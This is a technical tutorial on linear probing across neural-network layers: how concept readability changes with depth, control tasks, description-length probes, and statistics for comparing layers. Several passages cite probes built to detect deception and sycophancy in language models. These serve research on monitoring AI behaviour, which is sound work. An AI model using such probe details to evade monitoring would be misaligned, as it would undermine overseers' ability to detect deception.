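Mutual information never rises with depth, as the data processing inequality requires, while usable information rises and then falls. A linear probe on the pixels can reach 75% accuracy even though they hold 0 bits of usable information, because V-information depends on the probabilities the probe assigns. A probe that classifies three images correctly may give the fourth's correct label a very low probability, so a linear probe gets its best average score by answering "50%" every time.

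In the same network, a linear probe can read "the left pixel is white" at every stage, and "the right pixel is white" everywhere except at the output. If the network instead had to report edges, with y = h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃, "edge" would stay readable through to the output, but the output would contain no information about either pixel on its own. A concept's complexity therefore affects how early a linear probe can read it, and the task affects whether the probe can still read it at the output.

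### Concepts that gain from depth

In trained networks, the gain from depth is clearest for objects and scenes. Chormai and colleagues used Network Dissection, which matches single channels with concepts, as a baseline for their own method, and their results show how the concepts change between two layers of VGG16. For each channel, Network Dissection marks the image regions where the channel is in the top 0.5% of its activations and compares them with areas that people have labelled as, for instance, "wheel" or "striped". The overlap is the shared area divided by the combined area, and a channel counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the overlap exceeds 4%. Chormai and colleagues counted how many different concepts had at least one detector, then repeated the count without the 4% threshold.

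| Type of concept | Conv4_3 | Conv5_3 | Conv4_3, no threshold | Conv5_3, no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 10 | 31 | 35 | 47 |
| Object parts | 15 | 24 | 34 | 27 |
| Scenes | 1 | 11 | 2 | 31 |
| Materials | 2 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Textures | 22 | 24 | 31 | 29 |
| Colours | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The deeper layer has detectors for three times as many objects and for 11 scenes instead of 1, while the numbers for textures and colours hardly change. In a second version of VGG16, the number of objects with a detector rose from 10 to 38 and scenes from 1 to 10, while textures rose only from 20 to 28 and colours stayed at 1. Part of the increase in objects seems to come from stronger matches. Without a threshold, 35 objects were already the best match for some channel at Conv4_3, but most of these matches were too weak to count.

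Colour may still be easy to read in these layers, even though Network Dissection found only one colour detector. The method examines one channel at a time, whereas a linear probe can combine all of them. If "yellow" is spread over 50 channels that also respond to other things, Network Dissection may find no yellow detector even though a probe reads yellow easily. The counts show which concepts have their own channels, so they complement Kim and colleagues' probe results but cannot replace them.

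In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) used probes to compare an abstract concept with a simpler one. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on a tenth of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and probed several layers. For "snakes", they merged the 17 snake classes and used 4,374 images to train the probes and 170 to test them. Probe accuracy rose steadily with depth, and the concept seemed absent from the earliest layer they probed.

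They also estimated which of the network's training images mattered most to each probe. In an early layer, these images showed textures common in snakes, and in deeper layers they showed whole snakes. A probe called "snakes" can therefore rely on something like scales at one depth and on the animal at another. Since the network had learned to name each of the 17 kinds of snake, the rise in accuracy is expected, and it is weak evidence about abstract concepts that the training labels do not cover.

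Newer work confirms the rise for objects in several kinds of network. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) probed five image encoders, four of them standard vision transformers and one a transformer with a more hierarchical design. The encoders had been trained in different ways, such as matching images to captions or filling in hidden patches. Linear probes had to recognise 708 kinds of object in greyscale images, and they did better at deeper layers in all five encoders.

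### When a linear probe misses the gain

The shape of the boundary a probe can draw can affect whether a concept becomes easier to read in deeper layers. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, compared linear CAVs with a classifier that can draw curved boundaries. They used three networks that recognised handwritten digits, abnormal heartbeats and bird species, and tested concepts such as a loop in a digit or the colour of a bird's wing. For each concept, they trained both probes on 200 examples with the concept and 200 without it, then tested them on 100 new ones. The curved probe was more accurate overall, with its largest lead in the deeper layers, and its accuracy seemed to increase with depth.

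Crabbé and van der Schaar explain the lead with an example structured like the two-pixel image. Suppose a network separates tigers, lions, cows and zebras by placing their activations at the four corners of a square, with tigers and zebras diagonally opposite. A straight line can cut off any one corner, so each animal is linearly decodable, but no straight line separates the two striped animals from the two plain ones. The deeper layer has made the classes easier to read, but a linear probe cannot detect "striped" there, although a probe with a curved boundary could.

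This arrangement is less likely when a layer outputs many numbers. If the four groups of activations lie at the corners of a triangular pyramid instead of a square, a flat boundary can separate any two groups from the other two. Crabbé and van der Schaar also point to the number of dimensions. In their networks, the deeper layers were smaller, and linear probes often lost accuracy when a layer had about as many dimensions as there were examples of the concept. If a linear probe's accuracy falls in deeper layers, the layers may be small or the boundary curved, and the network may still represent the concept.

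The concepts in this study, such as a wing colour typical of certain species, were also associated with particular classes. They were useful for classification, so the finding that they became easier to read with depth again applies to concepts close to the task.

### Concepts that fade before the output

The second concept that Konz and colleagues probed was "high-low frequency", a visible transition from fine detail to a smooth area, such as fur against a plain background. Probe accuracy was highest in the intermediate layers and comparatively low in the earliest and latest ones. Konz and colleagues suggest that the later layers combine such transitions into concepts more closely related to the class labels.

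This result is weaker evidence than the one for snakes. The test set had only 20 images, so each image accounted for 5 percentage points of accuracy. The examples were also images that strongly activated certain neurons in an intermediate layer of another network, InceptionV1. A concept defined by what an intermediate layer detects may well be easiest to read at a similar depth in other networks.

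Better evidence comes from shape. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, used 1,200 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a knife with elephant skin. They trained linear probes to identify either the shape or the texture from networks that had learned to classify ordinary ImageNet photographs. Each probe had 16 possible answers, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

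| Layer | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, convolutional layers | 77.9% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-50, before the final average pooling | 66.2% | 80.9% |

Shape became harder to read from there to the output. Accuracy fell through AlexNet's fully connected layers, which follow the convolutional ones, and across the final average pooling in ResNet-50. The drop at the pooling step agrees with the rule about linear operations. Pooling averages 49 grid positions into one, and an object's outline depends on what lies at which position.

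When the networks chose either the correct shape or the correct texture for these images, both chose texture most of the time. Their last layers thus lost some information about shape, which mattered less to their decisions. An analyst who probed only the penultimate layer would underestimate how much the networks represent about shape.

*Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports a similar divergence in a study that identified the images people were looking at by comparing their brain activity with the layers of an image network. Accuracy in identifying the kind of thing in the image rose steadily with layer depth, but accuracy in finding the exact image peaked at an intermediate layer and dropped sharply at the last one. With the last layer, the search for a picture of an ostrich returned almost only animals, such as sheep, pigeons and dogs. With an intermediate layer, the results also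 shared the ostrich's slender, upright shape. This measure is indirect because it also depends on the brain recordings, but it confirms that the last layer can keep the category and lose the visual detail.

Texture, however, can remain easy to read in deep layers. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) reports results from linear probes for named types of texture at an early, a middle and a deep layer of several networks. The probes were most accurate at the deepest layer in every network except iGPT, where they were most accurate at the middle layer. The paper attributes this exception to the fact that iGPT is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. Such a network has to return to pixel-level detail near its output, so its most abstract layers are in the middle. In a classifier, texture can help identify the class, so it may remain readable through the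 final layers.

### Colour in untrained networks

If simple concepts are readable because early layers have learned to detect them, probes should fail on a network with random weights. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested this with artificial images, separately controlling which of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours each image showed. The probes had to choose among seven options, so chance accuracy was 14.3%.

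Linear probes on the upper layers of untrained AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks identified colour, shape and texture well above chance. Colour was the easiest, followed by shape and then texture. Probes on AlexNet's last convolutional layer and on ResNet-50 identified colour without error. A second set of images showed large letters made up of small copies of another letter. Probes on the same AlexNet layer identified both the large and the small letter in more than 60% of cases, where chance was 4.3%.

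Random weights can preserve colour because a random weighted sum of pixel values still changes when the colour changes. With thousands of such sums, a linear probe can usually find a combination that recovers the colour. The nonlinear steps also produce a few useful combinations by accident, which may be why shape and texture were partly readable. So high accuracy for "yellow" at some layer is no evidence that the network learned anything about yellow. An analyst can measure how much training contributed by running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network.

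Hermann and Lampinen then trained the networks to classify the images by one of the three properties. That property became easier to read than in the untrained network, unless probe accuracy was already perfect. The other two became harder to read, though probes still did better than chance, and their accuracy on these two fell from AlexNet's last convolutional layer through its fully connected layers. The images and architecture stayed the same and only the labels changed, so this is good evidence that the training task influences which properties become harder to read.

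The task does not fully explain the decline, because accuracy also fell through the fully connected layers of the untrained AlexNet. Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed these layers to 29 neurons each in the experiment with shapes, textures and colours. A layer that reduces thousands of numbers to 29 will lose information whatever its weights are.

Recent results on vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, show that colour is sometimes, but not always, easy to read in deep layers. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports probes for six colours in models from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families. The probes read activations at the layer after the image encoder, which converts the encoder's output for the language model, and were correct on 99.6% to 100% of new test images. *Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs* (2026),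 which probed attention outputs at different layers, found shape easier to read than colour, with the best results for shape in the middle to late layers. Its colour probes were fairly good at confirming that a colour was present but poor at recognising that one was absent. The two results do not contradict each other, because the studies used different tasks and probed different parts of the models.

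The word "yellow" can also stand for an abstract concept. Chen and colleagues tested whether a probe could identify an object's typical colour from a greyscale photograph, for example that bananas are yellow. They assigned one of ten typical colours to each of 708 kinds of object, removed the colour from the images and evened out the brightness. They tested the probes on kinds of object that were not in the probes' training data. Always choosing the most common colour would have been right 14% of the time. In a medium-sized version of the encoder DINOv2, probes at the best layer were right 43.8% of the time, compared with 77.0% for full-colour images.

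In most of the encoders, this kind of colour knowledge became easier to read from the early to the middle layers, as expected of an abstract concept. In three of them, it then became somewhat harder to read in the final layers, even though object recognition improved with depth. Chen and colleagues suggest that the final layers may specialise in what the encoder was trained to do. So even an abstract concept can be easiest to read before the final layers if the training task does not require it.

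### When the task needs a concept but the network does not

An analyst cannot always tell from the training labels which concepts will stay readable. In other experiments, Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet on images in which shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly. Afterwards, probes could read colour almost without error, but shape much less well. In two of the layers, shape was even harder to read than in the untrained network, although shape alone would have been enough to solve the task. When shape and texture both predicted the label, shape was easier to read. In both cases, the property that was easier to read before training was also easier to read afterwards.

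A small network that had to learn an exclusive-or function showed the same preference. Its input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. One half contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer could extract, and the other half a difficult feature, which required an exclusive-or computation. The difficult feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy one did. When the easy feature agreed 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more than on the difficult feature, although this made its predictions less reliable.

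Probes on the last hidden layer could read the easy feature fairly well even when it was useless for the task. They could read the difficult feature reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better. Simple concepts often persist into deeper layers because the network hasn't removed them, but it has to learn to compute an abstract concept, and it may not do so if an easier cue works nearly as well.

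Concepts close to what the network was trained to distinguish, such as snakes in a classifier that has to name them, are easier to read in deeper layers, but not concepts that the task allows the network to discard. These can include shape, fine detail and the typical colour of an object. An analyst who looks for them only near the output may wrongly conclude that the network never represented them. Because a network can discard even a concept that predicts its labels, the analyst needs to measure several layers instead of inferring the best one from the task.

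## How to compare layers for a labelled concept

An analyst compares layers for a labelled concept by training the same kind of probe on the same examples at several layers. The analyst then chooses a layer using one set of held-out examples and measures how well the probe works there using a second set. This takes little compute, since a single pass through the network yields the activations of every layer. It is harder to make the accuracies comparable and to judge whether the differences between them are larger than chance would produce.

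### Building the examples

Positive and negative examples should differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. Otherwise the probe may pick up some other difference, and the sweep will show where that difference is easiest to read. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) uses matched pairs to find a direction for deception in Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts in each pair contain the same unfinished true statement and differ only in the instruction before it, which tells the model to be either honest or deceptive. Because the instruction gives away the label, the probe reads activations only at the statement's tokens.

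Bajwa and Poesio's examples for sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false claim, show how hard it is to remove every shortcut. The model agrees with a user who is right in only 29% of the negative examples, so a probe that recognised only agreement would still classify about 85% of a balanced set correctly. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not check for this.

Simple baselines can show when a probe may be relying on a shortcut. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) probed 16 language models for facts about a word's spelling, including how often a given letter occurs in it. Word length alone predicted this count correctly 43.9% of the time, compared with 31.1% for always giving the most common answer, because a letter can occur three times only in a fairly long word. Only two models had probes that beat the best predictor built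 from simple properties like length.

Related examples must also stay together in either the training set or the test set. In an early trial with about 100 words, Acharya and colleagues split the examples at random, and a probe for a word's most frequent letter reached 100% accuracy, with its peak at layer 2. When they kept the test words out of training, accuracy was 35.8%, barely above the 30.9% baseline. With a vocabulary of 6,000 words, and the test words again kept out of training, accuracy was 84.5%. The trials differed in other ways too, but they show that memorising words can make a layer look misleadingly good.

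### Pooling tokens or positions

The analyst can give the probe one vector per example by taking the last token's vector, averaging over all tokens or grid positions, or training a small attention module to weight them. The analyst should use the same pooling method at every layer, or its effects will be mistaken for effects of depth.

Which option works best depends on where in the text the evidence lies. Bajwa and Poesio scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes that used every token scored between 0.737 and 0.774 at recognising high-stakes situations in conversations from a new source, while last-token probes scored about 0.69. For sycophancy, a last-token probe did best, at 0.879. The sycophantic and candid replies followed a template and differed mostly in the final word,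 so averaging over tokens diluted the difference.

Averaging also gives weight to tokens that carry no information. In the high-stakes training data, 53% of the tokens were formatting identical in both classes, and Bajwa and Poesio left them out. In image networks, averaging over the grid can hide concepts that depend on position, such as shape in ResNet-50.

### Choosing the candidate layers

An analyst can usually probe every layer of a network that has up to a few dozen, as Bajwa and Poesio did with the 32 layers of Llama. Acharya and colleagues instead probed 12 evenly spaced layers in every model, including the embedding layer, which holds the token vectors before any processing. This limits precision to about 8% of the network's depth, but it gives every model the same number of opportunities to produce a peak in the scores by chance, which matters when comparing models of different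 depths.

The alternative is to choose the depth in advance. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) tests a rule of always probing at 60% depth, the average best depth across the models in the study. A fixed rule needs no data for choosing a layer, and its score can't be inflated by picking a layer that did best by chance, but it will miss concepts that are easiest to read at other depths. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) recommends scanning the layers of each model, because the best depth varied with the model and the kind of bias.

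### The probe and its capacity

The simplest probe subtracts the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive examples and scores new examples along that direction. This mean-difference probe has nothing to tune, but it ignores how activations vary within each group. Logistic regression can give less weight to noisy directions, but it needs regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training data.

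Neither logistic regression nor the mean difference is always the better probe. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to separate correct from incorrect medical answers in four language models. The mean difference did as well as logistic regression, and a small neural network was not meaningfully better. On data from new sources, Bajwa and Poesio got the best results with logistic regression for deception and high-stakes situations, and with the mean difference for sycophancy.

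A small neural network used as a probe can draw curved boundaries as well as straight ones. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, used one to detect invented names, dates and citations. It had a higher AUROC than a linear probe on three of four datasets. The largest difference was on general-knowledge questions, where it scored 0.922 and the linear probe scored 0.834. These figures may be unreliable, because the results table lists identical values for AUROC and accuracy in every row.

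A flexible probe may learn the task itself rather than read what the layer makes available. For image networks, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, instead propose a probe that has the same structure as the part of the network after the split point and starts from its weights. They argue that if this probe cannot detect the concept, the network could not have used it either. This holds only if training finds a solution whenever one exists, which a small set of concept examples cannot guarantee. The probe also gets smaller as the split point moves towards the output, so worse performance at later layers may reflect either the layers themselves or the smaller probe.

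### Activation size and dimension

The same regularisation setting constrains a probe less at layers where activations are larger. If activations are twice as large at one layer, a probe needs weights only half as large to produce the same scores, and the usual penalty on squared weights falls to a quarter. The analyst can prevent this by standardising each activation dimension to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, using statistics from the training examples only.

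A probe can also use vector length to predict the label if one class tends to have longer activation vectors. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) avoids this when probing for the preferred one of two answers. For each pair, it subtracts the rejected answer's activation from the preferred one's and labels the difference 1, then includes the negated vector as a second example labelled 0. Both classes therefore contain vectors of the same lengths.

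A linear probe with more inputs than training examples can nearly always fit any labels, including random ones. With 900 examples and activations of 5,120 numbers, perfect accuracy on the training data is therefore no evidence that a layer encodes the concept. This risk is similar at every layer of a transformer, but in ResNet-50 it grows with depth because deeper layers have more channels. Reducing every layer's activations to the same number of principal components (the directions in which they vary most) makes the comparison fairer but may discard the concept.

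### Random labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained a probe on meaningless labels to find out how much it could achieve by memorising. The real task was to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising individual words. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

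| Probe | ELMo layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden neurons | 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden neurons | 1 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The large network gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the random one, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about the layer. Shrinking the network helped, but dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, did not reliably help. The best layer also depends on the measure. Layer 1 is slightly better on accuracy, but layer 2 is clearly better on selectivity, probably because individual words are easier to recognise at layer 1.

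Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as the standard baseline. The random labels in a control task must follow a pattern that carries over to the test data, such as a fixed label for each word. If every example gets its own random label, any probe will score at chance on new examples. That simpler test, which Mishra and colleagues also ran, can reveal a leak between training and test data but is a poor measure of the probe's capacity.

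A control should test for the shortcut that the analyst suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which activations from a model's written reasoning recover the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, so position can't be the whole explanation.

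Low selectivity is harder to interpret than high selectivity, because a high control score can come from the layer as well as from the probe. When a control task assigns random labels to words, the labels depend on word identity, which the layer may well represent. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task, although other tests suggested that the probe learned little by itself.

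### Untrained networks and description length

An untrained copy of the network can serve as a second baseline at every layer, as it did for colour. But with plenty of training data, a probe may do almost as well on the untrained copy as on the trained network. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) points out that earlier researchers had to shrink the probe or its training set to see a clear difference.

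Voita and Titov instead measure how much effort it takes to learn the labels. Imagine a sender who knows the labels and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both train the same probe on everything sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. With K possible labels and blocks that end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the number of bits is

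L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels of block i + 1 | activations)

where pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples, and the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1. A concept that a probe learns from few examples gives a short code.

For example, 800 examples with yes-or-no labels could be split into blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400. The first 100 labels take 100 bits to encode at any layer. If the labels in the next three blocks take 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 bits each at layer A, and 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 bits each at layer B, the totals are 390 and 490 bits. The lower total shows that the concept is easier to learn at layer A, which final accuracy would not show because the probes end up equally good.

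Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Code, real labels | Code, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones, yet the real labels took only 57% as many bits to encode as the random ones. Layers 1 and 2 are almost tied on accuracy, but the code for the real labels is 20% longer at layer 2. Description length favours layer 1, whereas the earlier selectivity result favoured layer 2. The results differ because parts of speech are easiest to learn at layer 1, but individual words are harder to memorise at layer 2.

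A second version of the method counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and it ranked the layers in the same order. The block-by-block version is easier to apply because it only requires training an ordinary probe several times.

### Test data from another distribution

None of these controls tests whether the probe will work on other kinds of examples. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes scored between 0.948 and 1.000 on held-out examples like those in training. On a new dataset where the answers were again identical and only the context made them deceptive, four of the five probes stayed above 0.95. On a second new dataset, where the answers themselves were honest or deceptive, the best probe scored 0.706. Mishra and colleagues found that the average AUROC fell from 0.776 to 0.561 when they moved from one set of medical exam questions to another.

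Harder data can also separate layers that look equally good. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* reports that on one set of examples, nearly every layer of two small language models had an AUROC close to 1. On more mixed examples, the best layer's AUROC was 0.009 to 0.060 higher than the last layer's. An analyst who uses a new distribution to choose the layer needs a different one for the final test.

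### An invented sweep

The following accuracies are invented for a model with 32 layers and a balanced set of 500 examples reserved for choosing the layer. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent examples is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.3 percentage points for an accuracy of 90% on 500 examples.

| Layer | Accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.0% | 2.2 |
| 4 | 81.0% | 1.8 |
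| 8 | 89.4% | 1.4 |
| 12 | 90.0% | 1.3 |
| 16 | 89.8% | 1.4 |
| 20 | 90.6% | 1.3 |
| 24 | 89.6% | 1.4 |
| 28 | 88.2% | 1.4 |
| 32 | 84.2% | 1.6 |

Layer 20 has the highest accuracy, but the accuracies of layers 8 to 24 are all within one standard error of it. A different sample of 500 examples could easily put the peak at another layer on this plateau. Mishra and colleagues found such plateaus in practice. They probed every second layer, and a median of 8 layers had confidence intervals that overlapped the best layer's.

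Comparing the error bars of two layers is a weak test, because both probes classify the same examples and tend to fail on the same difficult ones. A paired comparison looks only at the examples on which they disagree. If b examples are right only at the first layer and c only at the second, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose 17 examples are classified correctly only at layer 20 and 5 only at layer 28. The difference is 2.4 points with a standard error of 0.9, so layer 28 is probably worse. If we treated the two accuracies as independent, the standard error would be 1.9, too large to detect this difference. For layers 20 and 8, suppose the counts are 16 and 10. The difference is 1.2 points with a standard error of 1.0, so it doesn't justify preferring either layer. The paired test is still slightly biased towards the peak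 layer, because the analyst picked that layer for its high score.

For AUROC, the analyst can repeatedly resample the test examples, recompute both layers' scores and look at the spread of the difference. Related examples should enter or leave the sample together. Mishra and colleagues resampled whole facts, each with its correct and incorrect answer, because treating the two answers as independent would have understated the uncertainty.

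### Choosing a layer on a plateau

Choosing the layer with the highest measured accuracy would select layer 20 in the invented sweep. This is reasonable if only accuracy matters, but the selected layer may change from one run to the next.

Taking the earliest layer within one standard error of the peak would select layer 8. A monitoring system could then compute the score without running the remaining layers. An early layer also leaves more later layers to study, although only an intervention can show whether they use the concept. But layer 8 is at the edge of the plateau, so a slight change in the data could move that edge and leave the probe at a layer where it works less well.

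Layer 16, in the middle of the plateau, is safer in this respect. It is a sensible default for a probe that has to work on new data, provided the plateau has no dip in the middle. The analyst should choose the rule for picking a layer before the sweep, because choosing it afterwards adds another chance to select a lucky result.

The final accuracy has to be measured on examples that were not used to choose the layer. If 12 layers all had a true accuracy of 90% and independent errors with a standard error of 1.3 points, the highest of the 12 measurements would average about 92%. This upward bias is usually smaller because the errors of different layers are correlated. The report should include the whole curve with its error bars, along with the control and untrained curves, so that readers can tell a plateau from a peak.

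### How recent studies choose

Bajwa and Poesio choose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC in five-fold cross-validation. They split the training data into fifths, train on four, test on the other, and repeat until they have tested on each fifth. Because they use only training data, the choice of layer cannot inflate their final results. For deception, layers 11 to 20 all scored 0.996 or higher, and layers 12 and 13 tied at exactly 1.000, so they chose layer 12. This rule breaks exact ties but ignores measurement error. They also used a mean-difference probe to choose the layer, and they acknowledge that this slightly favours that method when they compare it with others.

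Acharya and colleagues split their data into three parts and tested on each in turn, choosing the layer by its accuracy on the other two. Reporting the peak over all layers instead would have raised average accuracy by between 0.001 and 0.019, depending on the task. This is a rough estimate of the bias from reporting the peak, since the probes used to choose a layer had been trained partly on the test part. Still, it suggests the bias is small when an analyst compares a dozen layers using hundreds of examples.

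Choosing the layer on test data can matter more when the layer is chosen separately for each condition. Mishra and colleagues trained probes on textbook-style text and tested them on three other styles of writing. In their main results, they picked the best layer for each style on the test data itself, and the average AUROC was 0.095 lower than on textbook-style text. When they picked one layer per model using only textbook-style text, the drop was 0.160. Someone deploying the probe without labelled examples of the other styles should expect the larger drop.

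Liang and Wang automate the search with Bayesian optimisation. Their method tests three random layers, fits a smooth curve with error margins to the results, and uses the curve to pick the next layer. After five such picks, it has tested at most eight layers. They prove that the search approaches the best layer as the number of steps grows without limit, but a complete scan of a 32-layer model needs only 32 steps. The search is useful when probes are slow to train. Linear probes on stored activations take seconds, and a complete scan also measures every layer, which the search does not.

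### Joining all layers

An analyst who only wants good predictions can avoid choosing a layer by joining the activations of all layers into one vector. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, did this to predict whether a language model would need a tool, such as a calculator or a search function, to solve a task. For Qwen3-14B, a probe on the joined vector had an AUROC of 0.957, compared with 0.920 for the middle layer and 0.929 for the last one. In all six models they tested, the joined vector beat the better of these two layers by 0.024 to 0.033.

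Sun and colleagues did not test the other layers separately, so a well-chosen single layer might have closed part of the gap. The joined probe also has far more weights to fit. For Qwen3-14B, it had 209,920 inputs and 900 training examples. Strong regularisation limited overfitting, and the AUROC stayed between 0.947 and 0.957 as the penalty varied by a factor of 100,000.

Unlike a sweep, a probe trained on the joined layers does not show at which layer the concept is easiest to read. Neighbouring layers of a transformer contain much of the same information, so the probe can spread its weights among them in many ways, and its largest weights need not be at that layer. The probe also cannot give a score until the whole network has run.

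The joined vector doesn't correspond to a split point either. The activation at layer 20 is computed from the one at layer 10, so the two cannot vary independently, and no later part of the network takes the joined vector as its input. The directional derivative used to compute the TCAV score is therefore undefined for the joined vector, and attributing the output to the concept at every layer would count the same contribution repeatedly. Joining layers works for detecting a concept, but an analyst who wants to trace a decision through a concept still has to choose a layer.

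## Where the best layer falls in different architectures and tasks

Probing every layer is the safest way to find the best one, but the model may be too large to store activations from every layer, or there may be too few labelled examples to compare many layers fairly. The analyst then needs a rule of thumb for where to start. For many concepts in language models, the best layer lies between 50% and 80% of the model's depth, while in image classifiers it is often close to the output. Both rules have large exceptions, so relying on a fixed layer without trying at least a few others is risky.

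### Truth in seven sizes of one language model

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, used linear probes at every layer of seven Qwen2.5 models to predict whether a short factual statement was true. They made each false statement by changing only the answer in a true one, such as the branch of the military in which a person had served. The probes used 100,000 labelled examples and read the last token of the prompt, which comes shortly after the statement. Error was measured as 1 minus the AUROC, so a perfect probe scores 0 and chance is 0.5.

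| Model size (parameters) | Layers | Best layer | Relative depth | Layers from the end | Reduction in error compared with the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 24 | 16 | 67% | 8 | 0.084 |
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 18 | 64% | 10 | 0.085 |
| 3 billion | 36 | 27 | 75% | 9 | 0.056 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 19 | 68% | 9 | 0.049 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 31 | 65% | 17 | 0.022 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 45 | 70% | 19 | 0.025 |
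| 72 billion | 80 | 64 | 80% | 16 | 0.018 |

The error at the first layer was between 0.40 and 0.48, close to chance. In all seven models, it was lowest between 64% and 80% of depth and rose again towards the output. Starting at 70% of depth would have been within three layers of the best layer in six models, but eight layers away in the largest.

The benefit of avoiding the last layer seems to shrink as models grow, though not steadily. But larger models also had less error to remove. With a million labels, a single-layer probe had an error of about 0.26 in the smallest model and 0.06 in the largest. Moving from the last layer to the best one removed somewhat under a quarter of that error in both models. This comparison is rough because the gains in the table come from probes with 100,000 labels, but it suggests that the choice of layer still matters in large models.

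These results cover one family of models, one kind of statement and one token position. Other work on related concepts points to earlier layers. For example, Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes worked almost perfectly from layer 11 to layer 20 of a 32-layer Llama model (34% to 63% of depth).

### Reading inside a layer

Somewhat earlier layers also worked best in a study of more varied tasks, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, which covers nine language models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Its probes classified texts in 24 tasks and 31 languages, using activations averaged over all the tokens of a text. The best layer was around 70% of the way through the Qwen3 models and close to 50% of the way through the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models.

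The study builds on work by Skean and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that intermediate layers of language models can do better than the last layer on many tasks. They treated each layer as a unit, while this study also reads activations at eight points inside every layer: after each of the two normalisation steps, after attention, at three stages of the feed-forward part, and in the residual stream after each of the two additions.

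The point inside the layer turned out to matter a great deal. With normalisation included, the second half of a transformer layer computes

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(norm(x_mid))

where norm rescales each token's vector to a standard size and then multiplies each dimension by a learned weight. In eight of the nine models, the best place to probe was norm(x_mid), the input to the feed-forward part. Analysts more often probe x_next, the layer's output.

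| Where the probe reads | Average gain in accuracy over the last layer's output |
|---|---|
| Layer output at 60% depth | 0.5 points |
| norm(x_mid) at 60% depth | 2.4 points |
| Best of all layers and points, chosen for each model | 2.9 points |

Moving the probe to 60% depth thus helped little unless it also read from a different point in the layer. In the smallest Llama model, the layer output at 60% depth was 1.1 points worse than the last layer's output.

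The probes used averages over tokens, which may explain the advantage of norm(x_mid). Suppose a text has two tokens with the vectors (30, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (15, 0.5), so the second token hardly counts. If each vector is first scaled to length 1, the average is (0.5, 0.5) and both tokens count equally. A probe that uses only one token would gain nothing from this, so the advantage may be smaller for such probes.

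An analyst can use norm(x_mid) to detect a concept but can't split the network there for attribution, because the residual stream also carries x_mid around the normalisation step.

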